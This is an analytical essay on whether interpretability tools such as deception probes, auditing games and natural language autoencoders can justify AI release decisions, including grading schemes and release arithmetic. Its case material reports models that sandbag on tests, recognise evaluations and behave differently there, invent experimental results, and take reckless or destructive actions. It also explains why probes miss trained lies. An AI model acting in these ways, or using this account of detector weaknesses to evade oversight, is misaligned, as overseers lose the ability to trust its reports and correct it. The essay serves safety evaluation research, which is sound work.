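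In the second phase, the blue team spent 80 person-hours training as many models as it had time for, each on one correct solution to a test. Cedar improved dramatically, and the team identified it as sandbagging. The team also cleared Maple, but it became less suspicious of Oak and ended with two correct classifications out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points. Because the training also raised the scores of some harmless models, it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging.

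Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, counting the trial game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Larger competitions could help. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes one with separate tracks for lie detection from outputs and from internals. Entrants in the second track could also use every tool available in the first, so comparing the best results from each track would show what access to internals added.

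### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe could catch at least 96% of deceptive responses with false alarms on only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe judged each response by its average score over all tokens, but the code had set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens. Setting the threshold on averages reduced the detection rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The probe then missed almost 27% of deceptive responses instead of 4%, so finding no deception with it would be much weaker evidence of absence than it had seemed.

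Those responses came from models prompted to play a role. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to lie without such a prompt. One, for example, assumes that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5.

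| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of the 2025 kind | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the linear probe's false-alarm rate stayed near the 1% the researchers had set, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the trained lies. The probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time, so the activations carried some signal, but the threshold no longer suited the data. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

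Probes can also learn something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on models that answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a conspiracy theorist. A probe's score was how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer kept its own prompt, but the prompt alone was enough to tell the true answers from the false ones. With the true answers also placed under the character's prompt, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33.

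Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether the probes were tracking instruction-following. They told the model to put its answer in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, so they were largely tracking whether an answer followed instructions. A new probe, trained on examples where following instructions meant answering falsely, scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt. The researchers still expect other hidden cues to remain. On one model, an earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for misleading cues but scored only 0.17 with the shared prompt.

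Detectors that read only text have the same weakness. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models. It caught only 2% when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote a text.

One response is to give up on a universal detector. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that their best single probe improved the ranking score by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. They chose those matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is optimistic, though their experiments on synthetic data suggest it is achievable if the type is known in advance. A claim of "no deception" therefore needs a separate detection rate for each type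 of deception it covers.

### The shortage of genuine examples

All these detection rates depend on correct labels for the lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. By strategic deception they mean a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some goal. They identify three difficulties.

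First, deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. To tell the two kinds of deception apart, researchers need to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

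Role-play is another difficulty. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene from a thriller that described the agent's posture. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction.

A prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

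Wrong labels can raise or lower a measured detection rate. If a third of the "lies" in a test are fiction or mistakes, a perfect lie detector will seem to miss a third of them, while a detector of role-play may score well. Labeling errors are common. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) changed about 25% of their labels in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* after a stronger model reviewed them. Cooney and colleagues checked a published dataset in which models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions, and their automated reviewer disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the supposed lies.

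Written reasoning can settle some cases, since a written plan to mislead leaves little doubt that the model is being deceptive. But labels based on written reasoning count deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, and a detector tested on them might recognise only the deception that models write down. Cooney and colleagues describe this problem as circular, because researchers need a way to detect a lie before they can prove that a model is lying. Their test can therefore include only lies that leave a detectable trace in at least one setting, and the measured detection rate is likely to be too high for lies that leave no such trace.

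von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by changing the claim. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, whatever role it is playing. Researchers can check this without knowing the model's intentions. A probe tested this way can support the claim that a model did not contradict its usual answers, but a model can mislead people badly without doing that.

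### Do planted mechanisms resemble natural ones?

Even with perfect labels, a developer has to assume that the search would find mechanisms that arose in ordinary training about as often as it finds planted ones. Some evidence supports this. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to assume the user's gender also used that assumption in 60% to 78% of held-out tasks where it was relevant. Their models trained to underperform at mathematics planned to do so on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. So training can instil something broader than a fixed response. If the auditor is looking for tampering by a malicious developer, the flaws to be found are themselves planted.

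The differences could make planted mechanisms easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a password-locked model's abilities are also easier to restore than those of a model that underperforms for its own reasons. But their red team trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so the models could sandbag without reasoning about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag by accident might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning.

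If planted mechanisms were always easier to find than naturally occurring ones, the measured detection rate would be an upper bound, and a low rate would be enough to discredit a search. The rate would be a lower bound if planted mechanisms were always harder to find, and a high rate would then support a claim of absence. Neither is known to be true, so a developer needs a specific argument about the mechanism in question before treating the rate as a lower bound.

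AuditBench provides the strongest evidence against assuming that detection rates for planted behaviours carry over to behaviours from ordinary training, because it holds the behaviours fixed and varies only how the researchers planted them. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. If two deliberate methods of planting the same behaviours differ this much, there is little reason to expect ordinary training to match either. A cautious developer would use the lower rate. With a prior of 10% and no false alarms, a null result would leave a probability of about 8% that the behaviour is present, compared with 5% at the higher rate.

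Planting more varied flaws would help, especially if red teams could train their models to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model might also recognise the test and tell lies there that are easier to detect than those it tells in ordinary use. The most direct check would use flaws that nobody planted. When someone finds such a flaw in a released model, researchers could repeat the original search with investigators who don't know about the flaw, and record whether they find it. The researchers would not have to decide whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The resulting detection rate would probably still be too high, because the sample would contain only flaws that someone had already found.

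## How severe a test a safety decision needs

Whether to release a model depends on how bad a mistake would be, even when there is a good estimate of a search's detection rate. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want far better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

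Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to people who know the consequences of a mistake. The same finding may inform many decisions, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. If researchers estimate a 2% chance that a model has a hidden objective, a games company and a hospital could reasonably respond differently.

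Heather Douglas gave the most useful reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists make risky judgements well before they have a probability to report. In her main example, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer examined the same slides of rat livers on different occasions and disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely. Any probability the pathologists report already depends on that choice. Interpretability researchers make similar choices when they decide which activations count as "deceptive" or which null networks are a fair comparison.

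Douglas is right that researchers can't avoid these judgements, but much of Jeffrey's division of labour is still possible. Researchers can publish their borderline cases and measured error rates, and whoever makes the decision can supply the prior probability and judge how bad each kind of error would be.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose that releasing a safe model gains 1 unit and releasing a harmful one loses 1,000. If h is the probability that the model is harmful, the expected gain from release is:

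(1 − h) × 1 − h × 1,000

This is positive only if h is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Safe models pass the developer's test 90% of the time, and harmful ones pass 5% of the time. If 1% of models are harmful, then out of 100,000 models, 50 harmful ones and 89,100 safe ones will pass. A model that passes then has a 0.06% chance of being harmful, so the developer should release it. If 10% are harmful, 500 harmful models and 81,000 safe ones will pass. A model that passes then has a 0.6% chance of being harmful, and the developer should not release it. The claim "this model is safe" passed with a severity of 0.95 in both cases. The decisions differ because the priors differ, as in Howson's base-rate objection.

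The same arithmetic shows how low the test's false-pass rate would have to be. The last column gives the number of known harmful models the developer would have to test, with none passing, to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

| Prior chance of harm | Chance left after a pass | Highest false-pass rate that allows release | Harmful models to test, none passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 8.9% | 33 |
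| 2% | 0.11% | 4.4% | 67 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.81% | 369 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.09% | 3,328 |

AuditBench's 56 models would be enough only for the first row, and only if the search missed none of them.

A second test could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its misses were independent, passing both would reduce the chance of harm from a prior of 10% to 0.03%. But if it caught only half of the harmful models that had passed the first test, the chance would still be 0.34%, which is too high.

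The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage would lose 100 units instead of 1,000, so its threshold would be about 1%. If it released the model at 0.6%, on average it would gain, while everyone together would lose about 5 units.

Evidence too weak to justify a release can still justify a delay. Suppose earlier tests have reduced the chance of harm to 0.05%, and the developer then runs a crude check that flags 30% of harmful models and 10% of safe ones. If the check flags the model, the chance of harm rises to about 0.15%, and the developer should hold the release and investigate. If the chance of harm were instead 10% before the check, finding nothing would not come close to justifying a release.

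### Interpretability in system cards

When developers release a model, they publish a system card reporting how they tested it. Anthropic has included interpretability findings in several of its system cards for Claude models. In 2025, its researchers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. When they steered against the model's internal representations of being in a test, it sometimes behaved worse. This was a relatively severe test, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured what happened to the behaviour. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind names this work as one of the case studies that influenced him.

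Anthropic's 2026 assessments rely heavily on a newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, NLAs indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

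The next major model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable so far. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the alignment assessment in its system card, interpretability methods regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even if its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Before releasing the model widely to its own staff, Anthropic gave a team that included interpretability researchers 24 hours to look for problems. The team found no coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later. This is only one case, but it shows that a search can return a null result and still miss real problems.

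In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. The actions were visible without interpretability, so the analyses added only the claim about the model's awareness.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the procedure in more detail. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator an NLA and transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. The investigator looked for places where the NLA's descriptions differed from what the model had said or went beyond its behaviour. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, such as knowingly making something up or internally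 treating the user as having approved something they hadn't. People reviewed the groups, and Anthropic concluded that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

Anthropic's account of this analysis includes no error rate for the descriptions, no comparison with unflagged transcripts, and no interventions on the activations. The release apparently did not depend on the findings; if it had, these omissions would matter a great deal. Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. In updating these claims for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites tests of covert action, observed behaviour and the amount of internal use, but does not single out the NLA findings. It had recently raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents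 in cybersecurity evaluations, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

Anthropic searched for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests by having a model grade 800 transcripts, without examining the tested model's internals. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Without a measure of how often the grader detects sandbagging, this is weak evidence that the tested model didn't sandbag, especially since Anthropic found that model unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

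Interpretability has a more direct role in Fable 5.1's safeguards. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier. Together they determine whether to block the conversation. Using the probe this way requires only that the topic be decodable from the activations, which is the weakest kind of claim about internals, and Anthropic can count the probe's mistakes on labelled conversations. A false alarm only triggers a second check. A miss is more serious, because the conversation never reaches the classifier. Anthropic therefore needs to know how often disguised requests get past the probe as well. It reports that bypassing the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

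Anthropic released the latest models in this series in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). A judge scored transcripts of the behavioural audit from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was internally treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts link this awareness to a specific choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, but that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

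The criticism matters because the audit is part of the evidence that the model is safe. If a harmful model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the audit's false-pass rate could be much higher than developers think. The 43% figure is a judge's interpretation of readouts, so it doesn't show that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness. Anthropic could test that by steering against the awareness, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. It could also score ordinary user conversations the same way, to see how often the judge reports test awareness when there is no test.

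The writer Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that Mythos 5.2's misalignment risk is low, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he describes Anthropic's assessments of severe risks as "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Naming that result in advance would make the assessment easier to fail, and so more severe.

### How far safety should rely on interpretability

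In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called working out what models are thinking a task of "overriding importance". He hopes for a kind of brain scan that would have a high probability of finding many different problems, such as a tendency to deceive. Auditing games with planted flaws are one way to measure progress towards that detection rate.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that this goal is probably out of reach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, they compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so a description short enough for a person to understand has to leave out almost everything, including rare cases, where many of the dangers are. They also think the field's record is poor. Researchers spent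 months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, but the components they found worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.

The compression argument is strong against claims to have completely explained a model, but much weaker against narrow claims, since a short description can be enough to show that a model uses a particular piece of information. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. But this approach also depends on probes and steering, so it needs the same controls. The deception probes that turned out to track instruction-following also used patterns across many neurons.

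By the end of 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, one of the leading teams, had moved some way towards this position. They announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring their progress on testable tasks. A team can test whether a monitor catches more bad behaviour than a simple baseline without agreeing on what counts as a full explanation. As with any explanation judged by its use, though, success is evidence only about similar situations.

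Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning, the usual alternative to interpretability, may be getting less reliable. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that companies need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems.

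Lindsey makes a good case that developers need methods that look inside models. This need is a reason to compare existing methods with the available alternatives, though it doesn't make them more accurate. If a model's written reasoning becomes uninformative, an imperfect probe may be the best warning available, and even a crude warning can justify a delay. Developers would still need the probe to have a high detection rate before relying on it to declare a model safe.

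Another obstacle, according to Lan and colleagues, is that hospitals and makers of autonomous systems can't use interpretability findings that nobody can certify. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and a system that traces each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. When an experiment fails, readers could then see which later claims are in doubt. They cite medicine's GRADE framework, which rates the certainty of clinical evidence, as a precedent. But they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

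### Four grades of evidence

Much of this dispute is about different uses of the same evidence. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as a form of evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but a finding may deserve some weight before it fully meets those standards. The following scale sets requirements for four uses:

| Requirement | Suggests where to look | Can justify a precaution | Can support a decision with other evidence | Can bear a decision alone |
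|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | Not needed | Result clearly exceeds at least one relevant null | Measured on nulls that keep everything except the claimed mechanism | Upper bound low enough for the costs and the highest reasonable prior |
| Rivals excluded | None | Obvious artefacts, such as keywords | Every known rival that would change the decision | The same, after outsiders have searched for more rivals |
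| Selection disclosed | Labelled as the result of a free search | Number of attempts reported | Confirmed on new data with all settings fixed | Plan registered in advance and every run open to inspection |
| Detection rate | Unknown, so finding nothing counts for nothing | Unknown, so finding nothing counts for nothing | Measured on planted mechanisms of the relevant kind | Lower bound high enough, including for mechanisms built to evade the search |
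| Independent replication | None | A second method agrees | An outside team reruns the analysis | An outside team repeats it with its own code and test cases |
| Match to the deployed model | Any related model | An earlier snapshot of the same model | The released weights, on realistic prompts | The released weights and safeguards, across the intended uses, repeated after updates |

A finding gets the highest grade at which it meets every applicable requirement. Averaging across the rows would be a mistake because ten replications on an early snapshot do not show that the released model works the same way. The false-pass rate matters most for claims that a mechanism is present, and the detection rate matters most for claims that it is absent.

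The last column has no fixed percentages because they depend on the decision. In the release example, a 10% prior requires a false-pass rate below 0.81%. If a harmful release would lose only 100 units, a false-pass rate of 5% would be low enough with the same prior. A regulator could publish the prior and losses it assumes, so that developers would know what they had to show. This requires more than Mahale's proposed rule for filing a claim, which is met when enough defensible analyses agree.

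No scale can cover rival explanations that nobody has thought of, so even the highest grade leaves some risk. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation is supposed to answer and how much error remains, which partly protects against this risk. Fewer unknown rivals could undermine the claim that a model uses a particular cue on particular prompts than the claim that the model is honest.

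It would be hard to justify releasing a frontier model on the basis of any current interpretability finding alone, because a mistake could cause such large losses and there are so few genuine examples of harmful models. Interpretability could more realistically be the sole basis for small, reversible decisions that a system makes many times, such as whether to send a conversation for a second check, because developers can measure the error rates of those decisions on thousands of cases.

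### Grading a finding about Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card describes several patterns, including "fabrication awareness". In the example, an early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. The model wrote that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. The NLA's descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

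The transcript alone proves that the model made up the result. The claim about internals is that the model, while writing the result, represented it as made up. Whether that claim is true could affect what the developer does next, since a model that knowingly invents results may need different training from one that has lost track of what it did.

The false-pass rate is unknown. Anthropic could estimate it by giving the model a tool for running code, then using the NLA to read the model's activations when it reports real results. If the NLA often described those results as invented too, its original description would be poor evidence of awareness.

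A serious rival explanation is that the NLA itself infers that the result is invented. The part of the NLA that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the same language model, so it may be capable of this inference. The activation might contain only the facts that the session had no tools and that the text reports a test, and the NLA could combine these into "fabricated" even if the original model never did. To separate the two explanations, researchers could find the direction that distinguishes invented results from real ones, remove it, and check whether this changes how often the model invents results. They would need to compare the effect with that of removing a direction fitted to scrambled labels.

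Anthropic says that the transcripts came from conversations its monitoring had flagged and that it chose the examples because they were interesting, but it does not say how many transcripts or descriptions the investigator searched. It also gives no detection rate, so the analysis can't show that the model was unaware in cases where the NLA did not mention fabrication.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated NLA findings about Opus 4.6, which is a reason to take the method seriously, but those checks did not cover this finding. They released code and trained NLAs for open models, so outsiders can measure how often the method is wrong on those models, but repeating the Mythos experiment would require access to Anthropic's model. The activations in that experiment came from an early snapshot, and later training may have changed the behaviour.

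The finding therefore belongs in the lowest grade and suggests where to look. It could move up to the next grade if Anthropic compared several real test results with several invented ones, a second method agreed, and Anthropic reported how many transcripts it had searched. Anthropic would also have to repeat the comparison on the released weights and let an outside team rerun it before the finding could help decide whether to trust the model's reports about its own work.
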